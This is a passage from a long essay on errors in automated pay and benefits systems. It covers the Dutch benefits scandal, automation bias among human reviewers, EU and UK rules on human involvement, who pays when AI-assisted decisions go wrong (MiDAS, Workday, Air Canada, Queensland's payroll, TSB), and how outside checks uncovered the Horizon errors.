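The figure of about 26,000 wrongly accused families was an early estimate. More than 69,000 people have applied for redress, and officials had assessed all the applications by the end of 2025, according to the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal). In a Senate debate, a member put the number of recognised parents at over 42,000 (Eerste Kamer records). Recognised victims get at least €30,000. The government told the Senate that the average after a full assessment is about €40,400 and that payments had passed €1.7 billion by the end of 2025 (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Families who used every scheme except the one for additional losses received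 an average of about €117,500 in money and support, according to a document from the lower house (Tweede Kamer).

Claims for those additional losses are moving more slowly. The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. But one of the main routes, run by a foundation, was settling about 300 claims a month when it needed to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At that rate, it would settle with about 4,500 families in the 15 months from October 2026, instead of 10,000. The government also blamed slow progress on parents' objections to their first assessments, in a letter published on 1848.nl, *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026).

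The children's position is still unsettled. The government had promised to reassess the files of all the children taken from their homes, but victims learned in September 2026 that it would not do so for now (EenVandaag, *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*, 2026). On 25 November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim. Three members of parliament asked the government about the ruling the following week (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

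### Automation bias

Reviewers in both countries worked under rules that made good review very difficult. But people with better information and more freedom can also let errors through because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to casework in *LLMs in social services*. They gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about food benefits. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49 per cent right. The others saw a chatbot suggestion with each question, and the researchers decided in advance how many suggestions would be wrong.

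Caseworkers whose chatbot was 96 to 100 per cent accurate scored 27 percentage points higher than the control group. On the 35 questions where some participants saw a wrong suggestion, the control group answered 38 per cent correctly, and seeing a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy on easy questions by about two-thirds, though only four of the 35 were easy. The caseworkers' ratings of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy.

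Training doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70 per cent chose to do, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 14 points lower on their diagnoses than the others.

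Showing sources may also backfire. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI system that cited documents. Accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. The dangerous cases were those where the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong. In these cases, doctors kept their correct answer 23 out of 25 times when they thought no citation supported the AI's answer, but only 8 out of 23 times when they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors judged the citations themselves, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a payroll clerk who sees a link to the union agreement beside a wrong recommendation could easily react the same way.

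*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, found that many earlier studies of automation bias had used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker effects, or none. This is a fair criticism of the older research, but the three experiments above all tested professionals on questions from their own field and found large effects. Those experiments involved no real clients or patients, and most included many more wrong suggestions than a good system would produce, so the 18- and 14-point figures should not be treated as forecasts for a payroll office.

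Lack of time weakens review further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study, people described checking less when they were in a hurry or thought little was at stake. A payroll clerk may see two hours of a porter's overtime that way and check it less carefully.

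Giving reviewers more information doesn't always help them catch errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who were shown the steps an AI agent had taken missed small but important errors. A new display that set out the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

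### When the model improves and the reviewers relax

Suppose a payroll model gets 4 per cent of its outputs wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors. The vendor then cuts the model's error rate to 1 per cent. The reviewers now see so few errors that they stop looking closely and catch only a tenth of them.

| Per 100,000 outputs | 4% wrong, half caught | 1% wrong, a tenth caught |
|---|---|---|
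| Wrong outputs | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors caught | 2,000 | 100 |
| Errors that get through | 2,000 | 900 |
| Outputs checked for each error caught | 50 | 1,000 |

The staff are better off with the improved model, since fewer than half as many errors reach their payslips. Even without review, only 1,000 errors would get through. But the review is now nearly worthless, because at 45 seconds an output, the clerks spend twelve and a half hours for each error they catch. The hospital may still be telling its staff that a person checks everything.

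The review could even increase the number of errors. If the clerks wrongly change just 0.2 per cent of the 99,000 correct outputs, they add about 200 errors while removing 100. This is realistic because people reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. On hard questions, caseworkers in the study by Gosciak and colleagues got only 65 per cent right when every suggestion they saw was correct.

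The fall from a half to a tenth is an assumption. Gosciak and colleagues found no significant sign that caseworkers followed accurate chatbots more often than poor ones, which is some evidence against it. But their participants answered 45 questions in one sitting, while a payroll clerk might approve correct labels for months before seeing a wrong one.

### What the law counts as human involvement

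Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having somebody click "approve", but European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't mention time, although a reviewer with 45 seconds can hardly consider all the relevant data.

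The EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid in December 2023. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A Dutch risk score would be less clear, because an official still had to find something wrong with the application.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in UK law. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act allows more solely automated decisions than the old rule did, but sets tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. For significant decisions, organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human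 intervention. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test may change without a new Act.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the design of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's eligibility for public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and override it. Under a separate article, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

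Article 14 also names automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, explains that providers must enable overseers to be aware of this bias, and that the Act divides responsibility for reducing it unevenly between providers and deployers. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had trained in critical evaluation and still followed bad advice, which gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough.

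None of these rules requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. A hospital could give its clerks a manual, a training day and an override button without knowing whether the clerks ever stop a wrong payslip. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued for such a requirement while the EU was still debating the law.

### Someone to blame

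If review catches so little, its main function may be to provide someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued this in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

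In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The Parliament Magazine notes that the car alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no charges against Uber. She was partly to blame, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had relied on one person to watch a machine that rarely needed intervention, which is a task people do badly.

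The payroll clerk is in a similar position. The audit trail records her name beside every label she approved, but probably not that she had 45 seconds to review each one. Loi and Spielkamp write that blaming or punishing their badly trained personnel officer would not achieve accountability. The officer's managers would still not have explained why they gave her the tool without the training.

In Michigan and the Netherlands, however, claimants and parents suffered far more than reviewers did. Michigan's governor appointed new leaders for the agency, and the Dutch government fell. The idea of a moral crumple zone is therefore more useful as a warning about how an organisation might use its reviewers than as a description of these two cases.

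There is also a good case for keeping human review, because a person can look outside the records, as Michigan's staff did when they finally reached claimants, and can listen to someone whose circumstances fit none of the system's categories. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, lists accountability, empathy and correcting bias among the reasons for human oversight. Correcting bias may be the weakest of these. In an experiment reported by the EU Policy Lab (2025), about 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as a fair one.

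The hospital's clerk could catch more errors if she had fewer cases. With 40 notes a day, she would have about 11 minutes for each, long enough to ring the ward. Some of the 40 should be notes that the software classifies as routine, since otherwise nobody would find the errors in them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food benefits, supports checking both kinds of case. When reviewers corrected only 60 per cent of the real errors that AI flagged, checking flagged cases alone was enough for 17 jurisdictions to reach the target for payment errors. Adding ordinary review raised the number to 24.

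The remaining notes would then go through without a human check, and the hospital should say so. If an error in one of them cost the porter her overtime pay, the managers who chose which notes to check would have to explain the decision, and they could not cite a clerk's approval.

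## Who is responsible, and who pays

If the hospital's managers can't blame the clerk for the porter's missing $20 of overtime pay, they can still blame the vendor, whose model mislabelled the porter's hours. The vendor can reply that the integrator configured the model badly, and the integrator can say that it followed the hospital's instructions. All three could be telling the truth while the porter is still owed the money.

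### The problem of many hands

So many officials contribute to a modern government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson (2014) calls this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, first published in 1980. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the same problem in computing, along with three other barriers to accountability: developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without being liable for what it does. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisited all four barriers for machine learning.

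Applied to the porter, the argument runs as follows:

1. Many people contributed to her wrong pay.
2. No single contribution was enough to cause it.
3. People have to answer for an outcome only if their own contribution was enough to cause it.
4. So nobody has to answer for her wrong pay.

The mistake is in the third step. If two thieves steal a safe that neither could lift alone, both are responsible for the theft.

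The argument is stronger when the people involved don't know what they are contributing to. Michigan claimants whom the MiDAS system had accused of fraud sued three contractors and nineteen agency employees, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). One employee, who ran the debt collection unit, didn't decide who had committed fraud and couldn't stop a collection. When people called her unit to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service. Another manager's staff prepared files on bankrupt claimants for the state's lawyers and had no procedure for checking the fraud findings. The court dismissed the claims against both managers, which seems fair to them but didn't help the people who had called to dispute a finding.

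Thompson proposes judging officials personally, by what they caused, knew and chose. This works well for a manager who ignores a warning, but less well when everybody acted reasonably on what they knew, because then there may be nobody to blame.

An organisation can avoid much of this difficulty by assigning duties in advance. If a swimmer drowns in front of ten sunbathers, it is hard to say which of them should have gone in, unless one is the lifeguard. The hospital could make its finance director answer for every payslip error, whoever caused it. She would need the power to stop a payroll run and to demand information from the vendor, or she would be in the same position as Michigan's collections manager.

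### A fine for a chief information officer

British banks already have to assign duties this way. Regulators approve their senior managers individually, and each manager has a written list of responsibilities.

In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, which a sister company had built and would run. The move failed, and many of TSB's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. The bank took until December to return to normal. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, and the bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

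In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. He was responsible for managing the bank's suppliers. The regulator found that he had not made sure TSB properly reassessed the sister company's ability to do the work or got enough assurance that the company was ready. He settled, which reduced the fine by 30 per cent from £116,600.

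Many people contributed to the TSB failure, but the regulator only had to show that Abarca hadn't taken reasonable steps in his own area. He couldn't excuse himself by saying that the supplier had said it was ready, which is roughly what the Post Office said about Fujitsu. The fine didn't directly help customers, whom the bank compensated, but it gave technology chiefs at other banks a personal reason to question suppliers' assurances.

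Few organisations outside finance have such a regime. No regulator approves a hospital's payroll director on the condition that she answers for its software.

### The organisation that uses the system

The porter's employer owes her the wages under her contract and the law, so to claim them she only has to prove her hours and her rate, not that anyone was careless.

Organisations have tried to avoid responsibility for their own software's errors. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline didn't give the discount after travel. When Air Canada refused the refund, Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

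Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. In February 2024 it ordered the airline to pay the customer C$812.02, including interest and fees.

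Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, and Air Canada offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked. The tribunal's reasoning is still hard to fault, because an airline has to honour what its staff tell customers, and it would be odd if it could escape that duty by replacing them with software.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, took a similar position on AI agents in January 2026, saying that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. If an agent mishandles staff records, neither the hospital using it nor the vendor that built it can avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

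Suing a government can be harder than suing an employer. Michigan argued that no specific law allowed the victims of MiDAS to claim damages from the state. According to Michigan Public (2022), the state's Supreme Court ruled that they could, because a right that nobody can enforce is "a mere hope". The $20 million settlement followed in January 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the class action had about 3,000 members, so the average payment was roughly $6,700 before any legal costs.

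### Suing the supplier

An organisation that has paid for an error may want to recover the money from the supplier. The Australian state of Queensland tried to do this and failed.

In March 2010 Queensland's health department switched to a new payroll system for nearly 80,000 staff. IBM was the main contractor, and the system combined SAP's payroll software with a separate rostering product. It soon overpaid some staff, underpaid others and paid some nothing. IBM had first quoted about A$6 million for the work, but a public inquiry in 2013 put the eventual cost to the state at about A$1.2 billion. Richard Chesterman, the retired judge who led the inquiry, wrote that it may be the worst failure of public administration in Australia.

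The state sued IBM that December, alleging that the company had misled it to win the contract. But in September 2010, while the payroll was still unstable, the state had signed an agreement releasing IBM from its claims in exchange for further repairs. In December 2015 Queensland's Supreme Court held that the release was valid, so the state lost and had to pay IBM's costs. The court did not have to decide whether IBM was to blame for the payroll problems.

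Queensland had a practical reason to agree to the release, because it still had to pay its nurses every fortnight and needed IBM's help to do so. A deployer's bargaining position is weakest just after a system fails, when it depends most on the company it might sue.

People harmed by an error usually have no contract with the supplier. The subpostmasters who sued in 2016 had contracts with the Post Office, so they sued the Post Office and not its supplier, Fujitsu. Suing Fujitsu would have been difficult, because English courts generally don't award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss, unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. Fujitsu has promised to contribute to redress, but has described this as a moral obligation, which is not legally binding. In 2025 Lee Castleton, the subpostmaster who lost to the Post Office in 2007, sued both companies,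 alleging that the judgment against him had been obtained by fraud. The rule about carelessness doesn't apply to fraud, but fraud is much harder to prove.

### The companies behind MiDAS

The Michigan claimants got further against their state's suppliers. CSG Government Solutions managed the MiDAS project, and FAST Enterprises built the system from its commercial product, GenTax. Both companies asked the court to reject the claims without a trial, but Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused in his March 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

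FAST argued that MiDAS was not a "person" who could violate anyone's rights. An appeal court had already answered this in 2019, writing that "MiDAS did not create itself." Both companies also said that the state had made the decisions. Lawson replied that a defendant can be liable even if it was one of several contributors, and even if somebody else took the final step, provided that step was foreseeable. This directly contradicts the third step in the many-hands argument.

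The evidence against CSG was strong. It had helped write the tender, which required a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". It had also recommended spreading a claimant's earnings evenly when the employer didn't reply and the claimant had no credible figures. The agency followed this recommendation, as CSG should have expected. In CSG's favour, it had advised the agency to make clear on its questionnaires that they concerned fraud, but the agency ignored this.

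Lawson found FAST's defence more persuasive, because the company may have had little control over the agency's policies. The agency had decided to treat silence as a sign of fraud before it began working with FAST. But FAST had configured almost all of MiDAS and had promised that its system would comply with federal and state law. FAST also claimed that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Lawson held that the good-faith defence protects companies that rely on existing law, not on a customer's instructions, and that Michigan law at the time required the agency's representatives to examine claims.

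The court decided only that a jury might find the companies liable. The claim also depended on the US Constitution, which mostly restrains governments. The court explained in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022) that the Constitution applied to these two companies because their employees worked beside state staff, used state email addresses and reported to a state manager. A vendor that sells payroll software to a private hospital would not be in that position.

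Two agency supervisors also remained in the case. One was the former director, whose name appeared on the fraud findings under the words "authorized by". The other was a lawyer who said he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and been ignored. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023), a federal appeals court ruled for both of them because the remaining claimants had not shown a violation of any clearly established law. That test protects officials who could not have known they were breaking the law, but it also means the first people harmed by a new kind of system may have no claim against the officials in charge.

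The contractors settled in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). The last four claimants received $180,000 (InsuranceNewsNet, *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*), or $45,000 each before any legal costs if they shared it equally. That is far more than the average in the class action against the state. But the court had refused in 2020 to let them sue on behalf of everyone else, so the companies paid little in total, although the state had paid FAST alone more than $51 million since 2011 (Bridge Detroit, *He took down Michigan's unemployment system. Now, he's struggling to fix it*).

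The settlement also ended the case before a jury could hear how the companies and the agency had divided the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing on who must compensate for harm leaves out other useful parts of responsibility, such as an explanation.

US federal contractors have a further defence, because they are not liable for work that the government lawfully authorised and directed. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (Kagan, 2026) that this is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, so a contractor must wait until the case ends to appeal an early ruling that rejects the defence. The case concerned a private detention centre, but the rule would presumably apply to software contractors too.

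### Mobley v Workday

In the most important current case about a vendor's liability for embedded AI, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's applicant-screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time.

US discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent if those customers had delegated part of their hiring to its software (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024). One difficulty is that an agent normally works under its client's control, while an employer has little control over how a vendor's algorithm ranks people. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) proposes a doctrine called "functional control inversion"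 to deal with this, and argues that Lin's reasoning already points towards it.

Lin has since allowed more of the case to proceed. HR Dive reported that in 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people. In June she went further on a claim under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday's liability under that law does not depend on its customers' liability, because a company that carries out regulated activities for an employer is directly liable for its own conduct. This may also help applicants who live outside California, since Workday is based there.

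All these rulings assumed that the applicants' allegations were true. They will now have to support them with evidence. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group. It also opposed a class action that it says could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

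- Workday is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".
- Two different companies built the three features in dispute, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- For most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that any AI feature scored or ranked them.
- Applicants reported the same results from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

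The comparison between employers could be a serious problem for the applicants if it is accurate. But both groups of employers reject most people who apply, so only a comparison of rejection rates by age would show whether the features made a difference. The applicants' expert didn't analyse age because the data the parties exchanged doesn't include it.

Workday's point about the missing evidence is more troubling. An applicant can't tell whether software ranked her, and she can hardly be expected to have a record of it. If nobody kept one, the vendor benefits. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The Michigan case shows how much depends on them, because a vendor that must face each person's claim separately may never pay enough to change what it does.

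### What the contract says about errors

Vendors limit their liability to customers by contract. SAP's standard cloud terms cap most claims in a 12-month period at that year's fees for the service that caused the damage. Oracle's standard cloud agreement has a similar cap, excludes liability for lost profits, revenue and data, and doesn't promise that its services will be free of errors. Large customers can often negotiate better terms, but a small hospital probably can't.

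Both vendors do offer an indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's losses from certain claims, mainly that the software infringes somebody's intellectual property. Microsoft, which also sells accounting software, has extended its indemnity to copyright claims over what its AI assistants write. So a hospital might be protected if the AI copied a journalist's article into a staff newsletter, but not if it underpaid the porter.

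The gap can be very large. Suppose the payroll model underpays 3,000 of the hospital's staff by $20 a week for 50 weeks, and the hospital pays the vendor $400,000 a year. US federal law generally entitles workers to unpaid overtime plus an equal sum in damages, unless the employer acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for what it did.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Unpaid overtime | $3,000,000 |
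| Equal sum in damages | $3,000,000 |
| Recalculating pay, and lawyers | $500,000 |
| Hospital's total bill | $6,500,000 |
| Part of the bill that the error caused | $3,500,000 |
| Most the vendor would owe under the cap | $400,000 |

The hospital would have owed the $3 million in overtime anyway, so its real loss is $3.5 million. Under the cap, the hospital would bear at least $3.1 million of that. If it bought the AI as a separate service for $30,000 a year, wording like SAP's might reduce the cap to $30,000.

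Even the $400,000 is uncertain, because the hospital would first have to show that the vendor broke the contract. That is easy enough if the contract specifies an overtime rate and the software ignores it. But a vendor that never promised a particular accuracy can argue that a learned model with a 3 per cent error rate is working normally.

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a cap on a supplier's liability. In December 1989 the English council of St Albans used software from International Computers Limited (ICL) to work out how many people would pay a local tax. The software overstated the number, so the council set the tax too low. ICL's contract limited its liability to £100,000. The courts held that this limit was unreasonable, partly because ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance, and in 1996 the Court of Appeal set the damages at £685,000.

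Five years later the same court upheld a cap of about £105,000 against a company that claimed £5.5 million over a failed business system. The judges thought that two experienced businesses of similar bargaining power could judge the risk. A customer therefore can't count on a court to strike down a cap, particularly if it had lawyers when it signed.

### Paying for a correct payslip

Some people in the software industry want vendors to sell results instead of access to a program. Intercom, a customer service software company, has charged 99 cents for each enquiry its AI agent resolves. Under this model, the customer pays nothing when the agent fails.

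It matters how the vendor counts a success. Intercom has counted an enquiry as resolved if the person confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. By that measure, if a porter gave up on the hospital's chatbot, her enquiry would count as resolved and the hospital would pay 99 cents for it. A vendor that goes unpaid for a failure also loses much less than it would by compensating the person harmed.

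Payroll software offers a better precedent. Intuit, which sells accounting and payroll software to small businesses, has offered customers on its most expensive payroll plan up to $25,000 a year to cover tax penalties. A tax penalty is easy to insure because the tax authority discovers the error and sets the amount.

A vendor could similarly promise to pay, say, $200 for every wrong payslip. If its model got one payslip in 500 wrong, the promise would cost an average of 40 cents a payslip. If it got 3 per cent wrong, the promise would cost $6 a payslip. A customer could then learn something about the error rate from the price, and from whether the vendor was willing to make the promise at all.

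Two things would make this difficult. If the vendor paid only when somebody complained, it would save $200 on every error that stayed hidden, so the customer would need an independent way to find errors. The losses could also arrive all at once. If a vendor's model prepared a million payslips in each pay run and a bad update made 3 per cent of them wrong, the vendor would owe $6 million after a single run. Vendors would probably want to cap these payments too, but the cap could be far higher than a year's fees.

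### What new laws change

Several legislatures have begun to rule out the defence that Air Canada and FAST tried. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that somebody else was partly at fault. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. These laws don't decide how the vendor and the deployer should share the cost.

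The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes much further, but only for some kinds of harm. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. The manufacturer can't limit its liability by contract.

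The porter would want to rely on these rules, but she could not use them to recover her overtime. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used for work, but not purely financial loss. Somebody who became seriously depressed after a false accusation of fraud might try to claim for the illness and any earnings lost because of it, though it is unclear whether courts would treat a wrong debt notice as a safety defect. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove in other claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

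Like the British rules for bank managers, the EU's AI Act assigns duties in advance, but mostly to companies rather than named people. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, document and test the system, build in logging, and monitor how it performs after sale. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, watch for problems, keep the logs for at least six months, and appoint competent people to oversee the system. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them. An integrator or deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

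EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay most of these duties. For uses such as recruitment and public benefits, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. Companies that break them can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't give the person harmed a right to compensation.

It also leaves out many relevant systems. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging and Michigan's automatic fraud findings would probably have fallen outside it. The high-risk list covers AI that influences promotion, dismissal and the terms of people's work, but a vendor could argue that it doesn't cover a model that sorts overtime notes because that is a narrow clerical task.

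### Should the deployer pay, or the vendor?

Always holding the deployer liable is easiest for the person harmed. The porter knows who her employer is, but she may never have heard of the vendor, let alone the company that trained its model. The hospital chose the system and saves money by using it. It can also check the result against ward rosters, which the vendor can't see. If a hospital could pass its liability to the vendor, it would have less reason to check.

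The main objection is that deployers would pay for faults they couldn't prevent. A care home with 40 staff can't test a language model, and may not be able to refuse an update. But somebody has to bear the loss, and the porter was even less able to prevent it. This justifies making the care home pay her, but not making it bear the loss permanently.

Vendors are better able than any one customer to prevent errors in the model itself, because they hold the test results and hear from thousands of customers. They can also spread the cost of an error across all those customers. If their contracts cap their liability at a year's fees, they have too little reason to spend money preventing much larger losses.

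Vendors can fairly object that some causes of error are outside their control. A vendor has no way of knowing that a hospital misread its union agreement, or that a manager switched off the warnings. Unlimited liability could also drive smaller vendors out of the market or make useful functions too expensive. These are good reasons to limit a vendor's liability to faults in what it controls, but weaker reasons for a cap based on fees, which applies even if the fault was entirely the vendor's.

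Article 82 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already offers a workable compromise. When an organisation and its supplier are both responsible for the same damage, even if it is purely financial, each is liable to the victim for the full amount, and whoever pays can recover the other's share. A supplier that merely processes data for a customer is liable only if it breaks its own duties or ignores the customer's lawful instructions.

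I would apply the same principle to errors in pay and benefits generally. The hospital would pay the porter promptly, then recover the vendor's share, and a standard contract could not cap that share at a year's fees. The law would also have to protect customers from signing their claims away in the middle of a crisis, which is what Queensland did.

Small losses would still be hard to recover. If one faulty update cost 5,000 employers $2,000 each, the total would be $10 million, but few employers would hire a lawyer to recover $2,000. The vendor would avoid paying for nearly all of the losses unless the employers could sue together, as the job applicants are trying to do against Workday.

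## Which outside checks found the errors

People can only claim for errors that somebody has found, and an organisation that gains from an error has little reason to look for it. In most of the scandals, journalists, tribunals, ombudsmen, auditors or courts had to look instead. Some missed the error despite having the evidence, and others saw it early but had no power to stop it.

Four questions help to explain why:

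- Could the check see the evidence, such as error logs, software rules and legal advice?
- Was it independent, including in who paid for it and who decided what it could examine?
- Could it compel a change?
- How long did it take?

### Horizon: from a magazine article to the High Court

In May 2009 Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, published the stories of seven subpostmasters who blamed Horizon for their shortfalls. Its reporter, Rebecca Thomson, couldn't see Fujitsu's error records, so the article could not prove that Horizon had caused any of the shortfalls. But the helpline had told several subpostmasters that nobody else had such problems, and the article showed them that others did. Later that year Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in 2003 after disputing shortfalls, helped found the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, a campaign group.

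By 2012 enough MPs had heard similar complaints from constituents that the Post Office agreed to an investigation and hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants. In its interim report of July 2013, the firm said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, which the Post Office emphasized. But the firm also reported two bugs that had affected about 75 branches.

This had a large effect, though almost nobody outside the Post Office knew about it. That month Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the company, concluded that Fujitsu's main expert witness had known of bugs and had not told the courts. The Post Office soon stopped prosecuting people on Horizon evidence, but it didn't give Clarke's advice to the people it had already convicted. Their lawyers first saw it in November 2020.

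Second Sight's investigators were independent in their judgement, but they worked for the Post Office, the organisation they were investigating. They repeatedly asked for more material, including its prosecution files, and the Post Office refused much of it. In March 2015 the Post Office ended the firm's contract, shortly before the investigators completed a second, far more critical report.

Richard Roll, the former Fujitsu engineer, had first-hand knowledge of remote access, which the journalists and accountants lacked. He described it on the BBC programme Panorama in August 2015. But he had left Fujitsu in 2004 and could not show that anyone had altered a particular branch's accounts. The Post Office could keep denying what he said until a court made Fujitsu's own witnesses answer it.

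The group action was the only one of these checks that could force the companies to hand over documents and answer questions. It depended on Therium, a firm that pays for lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds. The Post Office settled in December 2019 for £57.75 million, of which about £46 million went on legal and funding costs. That left roughly £21,000 for each of the 555 claimants, much less than many of them had lost.

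Money made a large difference to what evidence the court saw. In 2007 Lee Castleton represented himself in the High Court over a shortfall of about £25,000, lost, and was left owing about £321,000 for the Post Office's costs. The claimants in 2019 had lawyers who could fight for access to the error log and an expert who could interpret it. Their victory did not clear anyone's criminal record. The Court of Appeal quashed the first large group of 39 convictions in April 2021.

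### Why the auditors, the board and the government didn't stop it

The Post Office's auditors, Ernst & Young, had better access than any journalist, but a company's auditors look for errors large enough to mislead a reader of its accounts. If the threshold for a company of the Post Office's size were £5 million, two hundred false shortfalls of £10,000 each would total £2 million and fall well below it, although any one of them could bankrupt a subpostmaster.

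In 2011 the auditors warned management about weak controls over the Fujitsu staff who could change the Horizon system. This was a good reason to ask whether Horizon's records were safe to use in court, but the Post Office treated it as a routine IT issue.

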